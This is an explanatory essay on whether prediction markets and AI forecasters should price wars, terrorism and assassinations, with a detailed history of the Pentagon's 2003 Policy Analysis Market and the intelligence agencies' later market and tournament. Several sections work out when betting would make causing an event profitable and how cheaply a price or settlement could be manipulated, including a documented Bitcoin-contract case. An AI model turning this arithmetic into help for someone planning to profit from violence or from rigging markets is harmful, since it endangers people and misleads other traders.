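# Which questions should be off-limits to prediction markets and AI forecasting

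## What a priced forecast is and what can go wrong with one

A prediction market is a market in contracts whose payout depends on whether a stated event happens. Traders use these markets to bet on elections, interest rates, football games and the weather, and anyone can read a contract's price as a rough estimate of the event's probability. Monthly trading on Kalshi, which runs an exchange under US regulation, and Polymarket, whose main exchange is offshore, rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, according to Dai, Jia and Yu's *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026). Much of the money is bet on sport (roughly 87% of Kalshi's trading in the year to February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets* (2026)), but traders also bet on invasions, ceasefires and the fall of heads of state. AI systems can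 now estimate the probability of these events too, without a market.

People argued about whether some of these forecasts should be off-limits well before the current boom. The Pentagon dropped a planned market on Middle Eastern politics in 2003 after an outcry in the Senate. In December 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, approved a rule that lets it block contracts on war, terrorism, assassination and a few other subjects if it finds them contrary to the public interest (EconoTimes, *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts*, 2026).

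### How an event contract works

People in prediction markets trade event contracts. Each contract pays a fixed sum, usually one dollar, to the buyer of a "yes" if the event happens or to the buyer of the matching "no" if it doesn't, and the other buyer gets nothing. US exchanges listed about five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020 and about 1,600 in 2025, according to the CFTC's March 2026 notice *Prediction Markets*.

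Anna and Ben are trading a contract that pays $1 if a certain strait closes to commercial shipping on any day before 31 December. Anna thinks the chance is 40%, and Ben thinks it is 20%. Anna offers 30 cents for a "yes", and Ben takes the other side, which costs him 70 cents. The exchange holds the dollar and gives it to one of them in January. Anna values her "yes" at 40 cents, so she expects to make 10 cents. Ben values his "no" at 80 cents, so he also expects to make 10 cents. They trade because they disagree about the odds, and neither can lose more than the price paid.

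Suppose that warships gather near the strait in October. Traders who think the chance has risen to 50% buy every "yes" on offer at 30 cents, then at 35, then at 40, until nobody will sell to them for less than about 48. Anna can sell at that price and make 18 cents without waiting to see what happens to the strait. The exchange never sets the price, unlike a bookmaker, who, as the Congressional Research Service points out, controls the odds and adjusts them.

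Anna's sum shows why people treat a price as a probability. A trader who thinks the chance is q and can buy at price p expects to make q − p on each "yes", so traders have a reason to buy when their q is above the price and to sell when it is below. Trading pushes the price until buying and selling balance. People usually read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance.

That 30% can differ widely from the traders' average belief. Subramaniam Vincent, a specialist in media ethics at Santa Clara University, notes in *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes* that a rich trader moves the price more than a poor one with the same knowledge, because the market weights traders by the dollars they stake. In 2004 the economist Charles Manski calculated how large the difference can be even if traders care only about expected profit and each stakes the same sum. At a price of 30 cents, a dollar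 buys 3.33 "yes" contracts or 1.43 "no" contracts. Since every "yes" needs a "no", 30% of the traders must be on the "yes" side and 70% on the "no" side. The first group must put the chance above 30% and the second below it, but the price doesn't show how far above or below, so their average belief could be as low as 9% or as high as 51%.

In theoretical models where traders know the subject, dislike risk and have limited money to stake, the price comes close to the average belief, as *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. The best track record comes from the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange at the University of Iowa, whose prices beat the polls 74% of the time across elections from 1988 to 2004. Vincent warns that this record covers elections, under a strict limit on stakes, and that researchers have barely tested prices on other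 subjects.

Somebody also has to decide whether the event happened. It may be unclear, for example, whether the strait has "closed" if one insurer keeps its tankers in port for a day. This decision, called settlement, is supposed to follow the contract's written terms and named sources. The terms can be more complicated than yes or no. *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, a guide from the law firm Dechert, gives the example of a contract that pays out the share of January days with at least an inch of snow in New York. If seven of the 31 days are that snowy, the buyer gets 23 cents and the seller gets 77.

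### Making, publishing and paying

Anna and Ben's trade combines three acts. Each of them makes a forecast, the exchange publishes the result as a price, and one of them gets paid according to what happens to the strait. These acts are easy to separate, and other ways of forecasting combine them differently.

| Arrangement | Who makes the forecast | Who sees it | Who profits from the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
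| Private expert estimate | An analyst or small team | The client who asked | Nobody directly; the analyst draws a salary either way |
| Unpaid crowd forecast | Volunteers who each give a probability | Usually everyone | Nobody; forecasters compete on accuracy |
| Public prediction market | Everyone who trades | Everyone | Traders on the winning side |
| AI forecaster | A model, on request | Whoever runs it, unless they publish | Nobody, unless the operator trades on the answer |

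The distinction matters because a person can object to one act and accept the others. Someone who finds it vile to make money from a famine may still want aid agencies to have the best possible estimate of when it will start. Public markets are the hard case because they cannot forecast without the other two acts. The payment attracts people who know something, and their trades move a price that everyone can see. An AI can forecast without either. Its operator can ask it about a thousand assassinations in an afternoon and tell no one, and a ban on betting would not prevent this.

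### The case for asking about terrible events

Governments, aid agencies and shipping companies have to plan for wars and attacks with or without a forecast, so an early probability is valuable to them. In June 2025 many Middle East specialists dismissed the idea that the United States was about to strike Iran's nuclear programme, while traders put the chance of a strike by the end of that week at 58%. Seven B-2 bombers were already in the air. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), tells the story in CFR's *The Rise of Geopolitical Prediction Markets*, but cautions against judging accuracy on a single trade. An outsider also can't tell whether the 58% came from good judgement or from somebody who had seen the orders. Still, public probabilities for conflicts are hard to get by other means, as *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) notes, and a market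 costs the public next to nothing because the traders largely finance it.

Hedging is the textbook reason for having derivatives. Suppose a shipping firm would lose $50,000 if the strait closed. It buys 50,000 "yes" contracts at 30 cents each, for $15,000. If the strait closes, the contracts pay $50,000 and cover the loss, so the firm is out $15,000 whether or not it closes, instead of risking $50,000. In June 2026, the CFTC argued in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the proposal behind the December rule, that event contracts can hedge many risks that no traditional financial instrument covers. Froman doubts that firms use them much to hedge geopolitical events, because those with serious money at stake are more likely to buy insurance. He seems right about the markets of 2025, most of which were too small for anyone to buy 50,000 contracts on a war without pushing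 up the price.

Anyone can also check a numerical forecaster's record. A minister who says that war "cannot be ruled out" is never wrong, but if a commentator gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred events, about ten of them should happen. This benefit comes from publishing the forecasts, so unpaid forecasters can provide it too, although payment adds a reason to be honest.

Prediction markets work only if knowledge of the event is spread among people who are free to use it. In 2005, markets did badly on whether a prosecutor would indict Karl Rove, an adviser to President George W. Bush, and on whether Bush would nominate John Roberts to the Supreme Court. Vincent attributes this to the relevant information being held by one or two people, which left the crowd with nothing to pool. The same must be true of many secret military plans.

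### Five harms

The payment creates perverse incentives. Someone who holds "yes" contracts on an attack makes money if it happens, and so has a reason to carry it out, hasten it or let it happen. The CFTC accepted this point in its June proposal (Federal Register, 2026), writing that contracts on terrorism, assassination or war "could potentially encourage such activity".

Any market open to insiders can leak secrets. A soldier who knows the date of a raid can profit by betting on it, as US prosecutors allege a special-forces sergeant did over the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Heavy buying before a raid also moves the price, which the enemy can see. A foreign intelligence service might also bribe people with security clearances for information it can trade on.

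People can manipulate a prediction market's price or its settlement. Those planning an attack could buy "no" contracts to make an attack seem unlikely, a tactic the CFTC describes in the Federal Register. A trader can also pressure whoever decides, in the confusion of a war, whether the event has happened.

A published probability can affect whether the event happens. A 70% price on a bank's failure may prompt depositors to withdraw their money, while a 70% price on an invasion may lead the defenders to mobilise and the invader to reconsider. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) points to research on such "performative" predictions. The effect doesn't require betting, so an AI forecaster's figure on a news site could do the same.

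Repugnance is moral objection from people who are not party to the trade. The CFTC objected to anyone profiting from "the potential assassination of a human being", and many people would agree. The damage to public morale falls on people who never bet, such as a soldier's parents who see strangers online cheering for a raid that might kill him.

Economists have traditionally worried least about price manipulation. In the research that Dai and colleagues survey, a trader who pushes a price off course makes it more profitable for informed traders to push it back, and the effects of past attempts to rig prices faded quickly. This is somewhat reassuring for elections, where the price has months to recover, but less so for the decoy, because an attacker who buys "no" needs the market to stay wrong for only a few hours. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* also reports, from earlier studies, that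 well-funded traders can hold a price off course for meaningful periods.

### When causing the event would pay

The worry about perverse incentives comes down to a short calculation. A trader holds n contracts that each pay $1 if the event happens. As things stand its chance is q, so the holding is worth nq dollars on average. If the trader can do something that raises the chance to q', the holding becomes worth nq'. Acting therefore pays only if

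n(q' − q) > c

where c is the cost of the act, counting effort, money and the risk of prison or death. What the trader paid for the contracts drops out, because that money is gone either way. A plotter who has yet to buy anything should subtract the average purchase price p instead of q, and expects n(q' − p) − c from the whole scheme.

Someone who stakes $50 at 5 cents gets 1,000 contracts. If the event happens, the contracts pay $1,000, a profit of $950, which would persuade hardly anyone to kill. A stake of $100,000 at 10 cents buys a million contracts and a possible profit of $900,000, which is a serious motive. Both profits assume that an attempt would certainly succeed. If it would only raise the chance of the event from 10% to 50%, the larger trader's expected gain from acting falls to $400,000.

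The $900,000 also depends on a million contracts being for sale at 10 cents, and most markets on wars or coups would have far fewer. Suppose that sellers offer 20,000 contracts at 10 cents, 30,000 at 15 and 50,000 at 25, and that nobody else will sell below 60. Buying them all costs $19,000, an average of 19 cents each, and the most the plotter can make is the $81,000 that the sellers have staked. The buying also drives the price from 10 cents to 60 in public view. An exchange can shrink n further by rule, as the Iowa markets do. Their $500 limit, spent at 5 cents, yields a profit of at most $9,500. But caps also shrink the reward for people who bring in real information.

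None of this helps much when c is close to zero. An official who can sign an order on Friday or the following Monday could spend $2,000 on 20,000 "by Friday" contracts at 10 cents each and make $18,000 by signing on Friday. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) models such traders, using the example of a congressional staffer who can sway a key vote. For a terrorist who would attack anyway, c is zero and the winnings are a subsidy.

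The other factor is q' − q, how much one person can change the event's probability. It is large for the death of a single politician and almost zero for a city's annual burglary rate, which is why the CFTC treats contracts on general crime rates as harmless in this respect but objects to contracts on particular crimes. The fully hedged shipping firm is safe for a different reason. Closing the strait would cost it as much as its 50,000 contracts would pay.

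There is good evidence that some traders do this sum when the act is cheap. In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. A holder could tip the result by buying or selling real Bitcoin in the last few seconds. Dai and colleagues flagged the windows with unusually heavy last-second trading. When that trading ran against a side the market had given a 90 to 100% chance, the side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. A group of 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, made $8.2 million from the flagged windows in two months. The researchers identified those accounts by their profits and did not observe intent, and pushing Bitcoin's price for ten seconds is far less serious than violence. But the traders did respond to incentives. In August Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average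 price over the last 60 seconds, so a ten-second push moved the result by only a sixth as much. Accounts that had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in the 79 days after it.

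## The Policy Analysis Market, 2001–2003

The Pentagon paid researchers to build the Policy Analysis Market (PAM), a public, real-money market on the stability of the Middle East. On 28 July 2003 two senators denounced it as a betting parlour for terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before anyone had traded. PAM therefore left no forecasts to judge, only a design, some laboratory tests, a website and a long argument about what it would have done.

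### What the researchers planned

Robin Hanson, a George Mason University economist and one of the market's designers, gives the fullest account in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. In 2000 Michael Foster, who ran quantum computing research at the National Science Foundation, persuaded the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's arm for speculative research, to fund work on prediction markets. Earlier studies had found that such markets outperformed other forecasters on elections, the weather and printer sales, and DARPA wanted to see whether they would work on its own problems. It asked for proposals in May 2001, four months before the 11 September attacks.

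Two firms won six-month grants of $100,000 each that December. One of them, Net Exchange, worked with Hanson and a colleague, David Porter, on the project that became PAM. The team wanted to forecast instability all over the world, but it needed someone to judge afterwards how much instability each country had seen. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, charged so much for this that the team cut the list to eight countries. *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence* (Looney, 2004) lists them as Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey.

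For each country and each quarter, traders would forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth, US military activity and US financial involvement. They would also forecast US output, world trade, US military casualties, Western casualties from terrorism and a few "miscellaneous items" that the team had not yet chosen. Most of these are broad measures that no single trader could change much, so the incentive to cause an event would have been weak.

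The team cared most about combinations. It wanted traders to forecast, for example, how moving US troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect the kingdom's stability, its neighbours and the price of oil. Looney reproduces an example from the PAM website, which gives a price to each way that two events could turn out together:

| | Iraqi regime survives a month of war | Iraqi regime falls sooner | Total |
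|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's monarchy is overthrown | $0.30 | $0.05 | $0.35 |
| Jordan's monarchy survives | $0.20 | $0.45 | $0.65 |
| Total | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

The overall chance that the Jordanian monarchy is overthrown is 35%. The chance is 0.30/0.50, or 60%, if the Iraqi regime lasts the month, and 0.05/0.50, or 10%, if it doesn't. A trader could bet on the 60% chance directly by paying 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the Iraqi regime lasts the month and the Jordanian monarchy is overthrown, and refunds the 60 cents if the Iraqi regime falls early.

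Such numbers may not measure the effect of a decision, though an official would be tempted to read them that way. Suppose the United States would pull its troops out of Saudi Arabia only if the kingdom already looked unstable. Traders would then rightly assign a high probability to unrest after a withdrawal, even if the withdrawal did nothing to cause it.

### The market maker

The first version failed. In a simulation, a dozen students traded with real money for a few days but made only about a dozen trades. A hundred basic questions form 4,950 possible pairs, so a trader who wants to bet on one particular pair will probably find nobody to take the other side.

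The team's answer was an automated market maker, a program that quotes a price on every combination, takes the other side of any trade and moves the price after each one. Hanson later published a rule for this, the logarithmic market scoring rule. A trader who moves the probability of an event from p to p' receives

b ln(p'/p) if the event happens, and
b ln((1 − p')/(1 − p)) if it doesn't,

where a negative amount is a loss and b is a number that the operator picks to set the size of the stakes. Say b is $20 and a trader moves the chance from 50% to 70%. The trader gains $6.73 if the event happens and loses $10.22 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, that is worth $1.65 on average. If the true chance is 50%, the trader loses $1.74 on average. Traders do best by moving the price to exactly what they believe, and they can do it without waiting for an opponent.

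The operator pays for this convenience. If one trader moves the price from 50% to 70% and a second moves it to 80%, the payments for the two moves add up to the payment for a single move from 50% to 80%. So the operator's total loss depends only on the first and last prices, and on a yes-or-no question that starts at 50% it cannot exceed b ln 2, about 0.69b. Eight such questions have 2⁸ = 256 joint outcomes. If these all start out equally likely, the operator can lose at most b ln 256, which is eight times b ln 2. The operator can therefore offer bets on every combination of the eight questions for the same worst-case loss as eight separate markets.

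In the laboratory test, six traders set 255 independent prices in five minutes (the 256th follows from the others, because all the prices add up to 100%). The market maker was more accurate than a second new mechanism and a traditional market. This showed that a handful of people could fill in a large table of probabilities. But experimenters in a laboratory can score accuracy because they know the right answer, and they can make sure that the traders hold the relevant facts, so the test couldn't show whether volunteers on the internet knew anything useful about Syria. The mechanism also had an engineering problem, because a hundred yes-or-no questions have more than 10³⁰ joint outcomes. Most of the second phase was spent building a version that could handle that many.

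The team budgeted $50,000 for the market maker's losses, so it limited individual bets to a few tens of dollars. It had considered running the market inside government, but agencies faced legal problems in paying each other according to outcomes, and no single agency was keen. In July 2003 the team planned to open registration on 1 August, start trading on 1 September with 100 testers who would each get $100 to trade with, and admit the public on 1 January 2004. The PAM website still described an earlier, larger plan, with trading from 1 October and 10,000 traders by January. Hanson attributes the smaller start to doubts about funding.

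### 28 to 30 July 2003

The doubts about PAM's funding arose from the office that housed it. In 2002 DARPA had placed the programme that paid for PAM, by then called FutureMAP, under its new Information Awareness Office. Its director was John Poindexter, a retired admiral and a central figure in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s, whose conviction for lying to Congress was later overturned. The office also ran Total Information Awareness, a plan to search personal records for signs of terrorism, which had worried the Senate so much that it voted to end all the office's funding. The House had not agreed, and the two chambers still had to settle the matter.

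On the morning of Monday 28 July, Ron Wyden of Oregon and Byron Dorgan of North Dakota, both Democrats, told reporters about PAM. In the transcript, *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003), Dorgan reads examples from a sample screen on the website: the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, a North Korean missile attack and the overthrow of the king of Jordan. Wyden described a "federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". He put spending so far at $600,000, with $8 million more requested for the next two years, and said that the statement was based only on the website. Dorgan then repeated the charge on the Senate floor and added a bioterrorist attack on Israel to the list (Dorgan (2003), in *DARPA and the Futures Market*).

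DARPA took the page down within a couple of hours, according to Dorgan. The story was on television news that evening and in most of the large papers by Tuesday. At a Senate hearing that day, the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, said he shared senators' shock but also praised the office for being imaginative, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Pentagon dumps plan for futures market in Mideast terrorism*. DARPA announced the same day that it was pulling out.

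According to Hanson, nobody from Congress asked the team in the intervening day whether the accusations were correct or whether it could drop the offending parts. Wyden, in turn, complained about DARPA's failure to reply to a letter he had sent earlier that year asking about the office's research, including FutureMAP.

Sources differ on when Poindexter resigned. Hanson gives the date as 30 July, the day after the cancellation. *Press Coverage of the Policy Analysis Market* lists headlines that show a television report on 30 July that he would probably go soon, and most outlets reporting a resignation on 31 July. He stayed in the post for another month, and his resignation letter, which became public in mid-August, set 29 August as his last day (OODA Loop (2003)). The rest of the office's research ended two months after the cancellation.

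### Whether PAM would have taken bets on attacks

Hanson says the senators complained "falsely" that people would be able to bet on individual terrorist attacks. The design mostly supports him. The basic markets covered quarterly measures of unrest and growth. Looney, who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School and had no part in the project, agrees that the list of likely markets did not include assassinations.

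But the senators hadn't invented their examples. Net Exchange's president, Charles Polk, had put Arafat's assassination and the North Korean missile attack on the sample screen as colourful illustrations of the miscellaneous items. The website used the Jordanian coup as its worked example. The Department of Defense's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (May 2003) described FutureMAP in terms of predicting a bioweapons attack on Israel, as Hanson acknowledges. Even DARPA's statement cancelling the project, *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), gave the project's purpose as using markets to "predict and thereby prevent terrorist attacks".

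So the senators were wrong about what the first traders would have found, but they had good reason to believe what they said. The team had left a slot for miscellaneous events, and the only public examples were violent. Dorgan was also right about the plan to forecast US military casualties, which upset people at least as much. On 29 July, in Federal Document Clearing House's *U.S. Senator Ron Wyden Holds News Conference Following Closed Policy Luncheon* (2003), he objected that people could bet on how many American soldiers would die while soldiers were dying in Iraq. Hanson's own list of things to forecast included US military casualties.

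### Whether terrorists could profit or mislead

Wyden asked why terrorists wouldn't bet online, either to raise money for al-Qaeda or to mislead the authorities. According to the website, a trader needed only a user name and a deposit, and DARPA would not see anyone's identity or funds.

At the planned scale, a plotter could have made very little money. A $30 bet at 5 cents buys 600 contracts and can earn at most $570. A plotter might open hundreds of accounts, but the market maker would raise the price with each purchase, whichever account made it. If $50,000 had to cover the market maker's worst-case loss on a hundred yes-or-no questions starting at 50%, its liquidity parameter b would be about $720. On an event that started at 5%, a plotter could then win at most b ln 20, or about $2,200, with any number of accounts. Looney also thought that the limits made it very unlikely that terrorists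 would earn much. The objection that plotters could profit applies to a bigger market, and the team did hope to grow.

Misleading people would have been easier. With the same b, an attacker could have pushed the chance of an attack from 30% down to 10% and lost only about $790 if the attack took place. That amount could have been split into $30 bets from 27 accounts. Informed traders could have corrected the price, but only if there were any and they noticed in time. The team began laboratory experiments on manipulation at the outset, but in its cancellation notice DARPA still listed manipulation by adversaries among the programme's unsolved problems.

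Hanson replied to Wyden that a terrorist who bet would be giving up information for money, so the government would be "bribing them to tell us what they are going to do" (quoted in Crooked Timber's *Roll the bones*, 2003). But the cap on bets also limits the bribe, and few people would betray a plot for $570. A bribe large enough to tempt an insider is also large enough to pay for the attack, unless the authorities spot the trade and act on it first.

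Three days after the press conference, Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, argued that anonymous trading would let a few people manipulate a thinly traded market and create false calm or false alarm, but that without anonymity, anyone who knew about a plot would be afraid to trade. In *Terrorism*, Stiglitz (2003) also objected that traders who can profit from a disaster have less reason to prevent it, like the owner of a house insured for 110% of its value. He added that a market would let the rich hedge against terrorism and leave everybody else exposed. Looney answers that nobody could hedge much with bets of at most $100, and that rich people already have insurance.

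### The option trades before 11 September

In principle, terrorists could already bet on their own attacks in the stock market, so they didn't need PAM. Looney points out that US shares fell 4.9% after the attacks on the World Trade Center, and mentions the widespread suspicion that terrorists had bet against airline and hotel shares beforehand.

The suspicion was reasonable, because in the days before the attacks traders had bought unusual numbers of put options, which pay off when a share price falls, on the parent companies of United Airlines and American Airlines. The 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry, reported in 2004 that it had found an innocent explanation for every suspicious trade. A single US institutional investor with no conceivable ties to al-Qaeda had bought 95% of the United puts on 6 September, as part of a strategy that included buying 115,000 shares in American Airlines'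 parent company. Much of the trading in American on 10 September came from readers of an options newsletter that had recommended the trades the day before.

The economist Bryan Caplan used this finding to answer the risk specialist Kip Viscusi, who had objected that people could bet on an attack and then carry it out (Econlib's *Viscusi on Risk* (2007)). The finding is decent evidence, since the plotters could have traded in a large, liquid market and apparently did not, perhaps because trading would have left a trail. But it covers only one group, and people who were willing to die for a cause may care less about money than most.

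The finding also weakens Hanson's idea that a market could bribe plotters to reveal their plans. If the plotters didn't trade when they could have made millions, it is hard to see why they would have given themselves away for less. The option trades also looked just like a warning. An analyst watching them on 10 September might have concluded that somebody knew something bad about the two airlines, and would have been right only by coincidence, because the trades were unrelated to the plot.

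### What a price could have told anyone

Combining scattered information was a better argument for PAM than catching terrorists as they traded. James Surowiecki, a journalist then writing about the wisdom of crowds, argued in *Slate* on 30 July that plenty of relevant information had existed before 11 September but that no mechanism had brought it together. A well-designed market might have done so, because it would have rewarded people for what they knew, regardless of rank or agency.

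Looney tests this claim on two accidents. When the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, investors singled out the shares of Morton Thiokol, which had made the faulty part, months before an official panel identified it. The economists who documented this couldn't explain how investors had known. After the Columbia disaster in 2003, investors marked down the shares of Thiokol's new owner by about the same percentage, but this time the fault seems to have lain with foam on a fuel tank made by a Lockheed Martin unit. The journalist Daniel Gross, whom Looney quotes, thought traders were remembering the earlier accident.

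Surowiecki's argument also depends on who would have been trading. The scattered clues of 2001 were in FBI and CIA files, and a public website would have reached few of the people who had access to them. Stiglitz asked whether 1,000 selected traders were likely to know of plots that the agencies had missed, and suggested that any who did should be investigated, not rewarded. His objection is hard to answer for plots but much weaker for questions such as how fast Saudi Arabia's non-oil economy will grow next year, about which businesspeople, academics and local journalists all know a little. Looney concludes that PAM would have worked best on matters of general interest and worst on immediate threats.

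Even well-informed traders would have faced a further difficulty, because the government meant to act on the prices. In its cancellation notice, DARPA asked whether people would keep trading once the authorities were using the market to stop attacks. Suppose a leader has a 40% chance of being killed without extra guards and a 5% chance with them, and the authorities send guards whenever the price of a contract on the killing goes above 10 cents. A price above 10 cents is then too high because the guards will come, and a price at or below 10 cents is too low because they won't. Traders who understand this will keep the price near 10 cents, where it reveals little about the underlying danger. Looney dismisses the problem as a straw man because PAM was unlikely to offer such contracts, and suggests that conditional contracts could handle it by pricing the killing separately with and without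 guards.

Crooked Timber's *Hayekian markets reconsidered* (2003) raised a more practical objection. If the price of a contract on an attack from Saudi Arabia suddenly rose, nobody would know why, and no government could go to war on that basis. The most it could do is tell its analysts to look harder. That would still be useful if the analysts had been looking elsewhere, and DARPA's web page for the programme, *FutureMap*, did describe markets as an early warning system that would react to knowledge held by only a few people.

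### The moral objection

Wyden and Dorgan objected to the market regardless of its accuracy, because they thought betting on terrorism was wrong and a government shouldn't organise it. Dorgan asked how Americans would feel if another country opened a betting parlour on the assassination of an American politician. He also asked how the king of Jordan, an ally, would feel on learning that the Pentagon was taking bets on his overthrow. Wyden added that anyone with inside knowledge of an attack should call the FBI.

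Hanson told Reason that intelligence work already involves spending money to find out about gruesome things such as war and terrorism, and that a market would be another way to do it. This answers the charge that paying for such information is wrong, since spies and informers are paid too. But an informer's fee, unlike a trader's winnings, doesn't depend on an attack happening. Hanson's argument also doesn't address the king of Jordan's complaint, which was about publication. The CIA can estimate his chances of survival every week without insulting him if it keeps the estimate secret. Looney proposed that public sites supply background forecasts, while government analysts, perhaps with a few invited outsiders, trade on the sensitive questions in a closed market. The intelligence agencies later ran such a market.

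Despite the outcry, DARPA gave up only the market. It said in the same notice that it should continue funding research into tools to predict terrorist acts.

### Hanson's case for real terrorism futures

Hanson insisted that PAM was never a terrorism market, but he later argued in *Designing Real Terrorism Futures* (2006) that a real one might be worth having. An investor who blogs as Peter summarised and criticised a version of the paper in *Terrorism Futures* (2005). According to Peter, Hanson thought that markets could help predict which targets and methods terrorists would choose, and that to be useful they might only need to tell one-in-a-thousand risks from one-in-a-million risks.

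The arithmetic behind this is sound. An attack that would do $1 billion of damage has an expected cost of $1 million if its chance is one in a thousand, but only $1,000 if its chance is one in a million. A $100,000 barrier is worth building only in the first case. Officials with thousands of possible targets to protect have to make such choices constantly.

A market probably could not draw this distinction. At a price of a tenth of a cent, somebody who thinks the event is practically impossible must put up 99.9 cents to earn 0.1 cents, a return of about 0.1%. A savings account usually pays more over a year, so unless the exchange paid interest on deposits, few people would bother to correct a price that was a thousand times too high. Peter doubted that officials would act on the prices, because much of the money meant for defence against terrorism went on political favours. A price showing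 which targets needed protection would make this more embarrassing but might not stop it.

Hanson also answered the objections of 2003. To limit perverse incentives, he would reduce traders' anonymity, though Peter thought the "reduced" level was about as much anonymity as the US government would allow anyway. Hanson would also hide some prices, apparently those on attacks expected within days, so that people could still forecast and get paid without outsiders seeing the result. Peter pointed out that traders can work out a hidden price from the money left in their accounts, so the exchange would have to hide their balances as well, and people who can't see their balances may stop trading. Hanson rated terrorism futures well below other uses, such as forecasting how a change in the homeland security budget would affect the harm terrorists do.

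### How the press judged it

Most of the early headlines were scathing. The *New York Times* ran an editorial called "Poindexter's Follies", and the *Detroit Free Press* called the idea a "stupid pentagon plan". Hanson later tested whether better-informed articles were more favourable to PAM. Independent raters scored 396 articles for favourability on a seven-point scale, and Hanson compared the scores with six signs that an article was well informed. Articles tended to be more favourable if they mentioned someone with firsthand knowledge, appeared later, were longer, were news instead of opinion, or ran in a prestigious or less frequent publication, as Econlib (2005) reports. By Hanson's estimate, a 2,000-word news article that mentioned an insider and appeared in a prestigious monthly a hundred days after the controversy would have been solidly favourable (*terrorism futures*).

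Hanson concluded that policy had followed the uninformed view. He had helped design the market, so he had a stake in the answer, though the independent raters are some protection against that. I worry more about what his indicators measure than about which ones he chose. The people with firsthand knowledge of PAM were mostly the people building it, so an article that mentioned one would probably give their side. One reader of the Econlib post also suggested another reason why later articles were more favorable, which is that it simply takes time to develop a rationale for a bad idea.

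Another commenter on the post, dsquared, doubted that there had been much of a project to save. The website consisted of five plain pages, with nothing about who would hold the deposits, how the exchange would handle disputes or who could legally take part. Tradesports, a commercial exchange, had also attracted little trading on the US terror alert level. Hanson replied that the team had working prototype software, had already dealt with many of these issues and had been a month away from its first hundred users.

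Economists were also divided. On 31 July 2003, the day the *Los Angeles Times* printed Stiglitz's attack, the *New York Times* ran a column by the economist Hal Varian headlined "A Good Idea With Bad Press".

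## Forecasting inside government: the intelligence agencies' market and tournament

In 2010, seven years after the Pentagon cancelled PAM, the US intelligence agencies opened their own prediction market. It ran on their classified network for a decade, and people traded in points instead of dollars. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the agencies' counterpart to DARPA, also began a four-year forecasting tournament with volunteers from the public. The two projects help to show how much accuracy a government would lose if it forecast wars and coups without public trading or real money, which the argument over PAM had left unresolved.

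### The classified market

IARPA and an office under the Director of National Intelligence set up the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM) for government employees with top-secret clearance. About 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts there over its lifetime (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*), but only several hundred traded regularly (Stastny and Lehner 2018, *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*). The organisers used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest, so a trader who knew about a secret raid, or could influence one, could not profit by betting on it.

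The real questions remain secret, but Stastny and Lehner made one up in the same style: will two armed groups have a lethal confrontation before 1 January 2014, defined as a clash that kills at least 100 of their members within a week, with at least ten dead on each side? The market's administrators settled questions using the BBC, Reuters or the *Economist*'s website, or at least two independent reports, and they could void a question if the outcome was too unclear.

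### Whether it beat the agencies' own reports

Intelligence reports rarely give numerical probabilities, so Stastny and Lehner had to work out what the reports implied. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports that the agencies issued between October 2012 and May 2014, and turned each into a question for the market. Five experienced analysts who didn't trade on the market divided up the questions. For each one, they gave their own probability, read the report, and then wrote down the probability they thought the report implied. On a scale from 0 (a perfect forecast) to 1 (a completely wrong one), the average error was 0.302 for the market and 0.416 for the reports.

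The market's fresher news probably explains little of the gap, even though the questions went up between 13 and 237 days after each report. The market's lead was smaller when the delay was longer, and when the readers adjusted a report's implied forecast for recent events, the error fell only to 0.394. Part of the problem was that the reports were vague. Two or more readers judged 83 of the questions, and on 22 of those their readings of the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more.

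David Mandel, a researcher at Canada's defence research agency, reanalysed the data in *Too soon to tell* (2019) and was less impressed. He used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The market scored 0.188. The readers' own forecasts, made alone before they opened the reports, scored 0.194, a difference well within chance. After they read the reports, their forecasts scored 0.150, slightly better than the market. The probabilities they attributed to the reports also tended to follow their own opinions, so the original study partly compared the market with five analysts' guesses at what the reports' writers had meant. Mandel added that the traders chose which questions to answer and when to update, while analysts must answer the questions policymakers ask.

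The market's prices were also too high. Fifteen events were priced between 60% and 80%, and four of them happened. Stastny and Lehner's figures imply that 18 of the 99 events happened, so answering 18% every time would have given an average error of about 0.30, the same as the market's. Nobody knew that rate in advance, but the comparison shows that beating the reports was not a very demanding test.

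### The tournament

IARPA's tournament, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), gave five university groups about 500 questions to forecast, ranging from whether particular leaders would stay in power to which countries the World Health Organization would declare free of Ebola, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It relied mainly on prediction polls, in which people enter a probability instead of trading. It also trained forecasters to start from base rates, put some of them in teams, and gave more weight to forecasts from people with good records.

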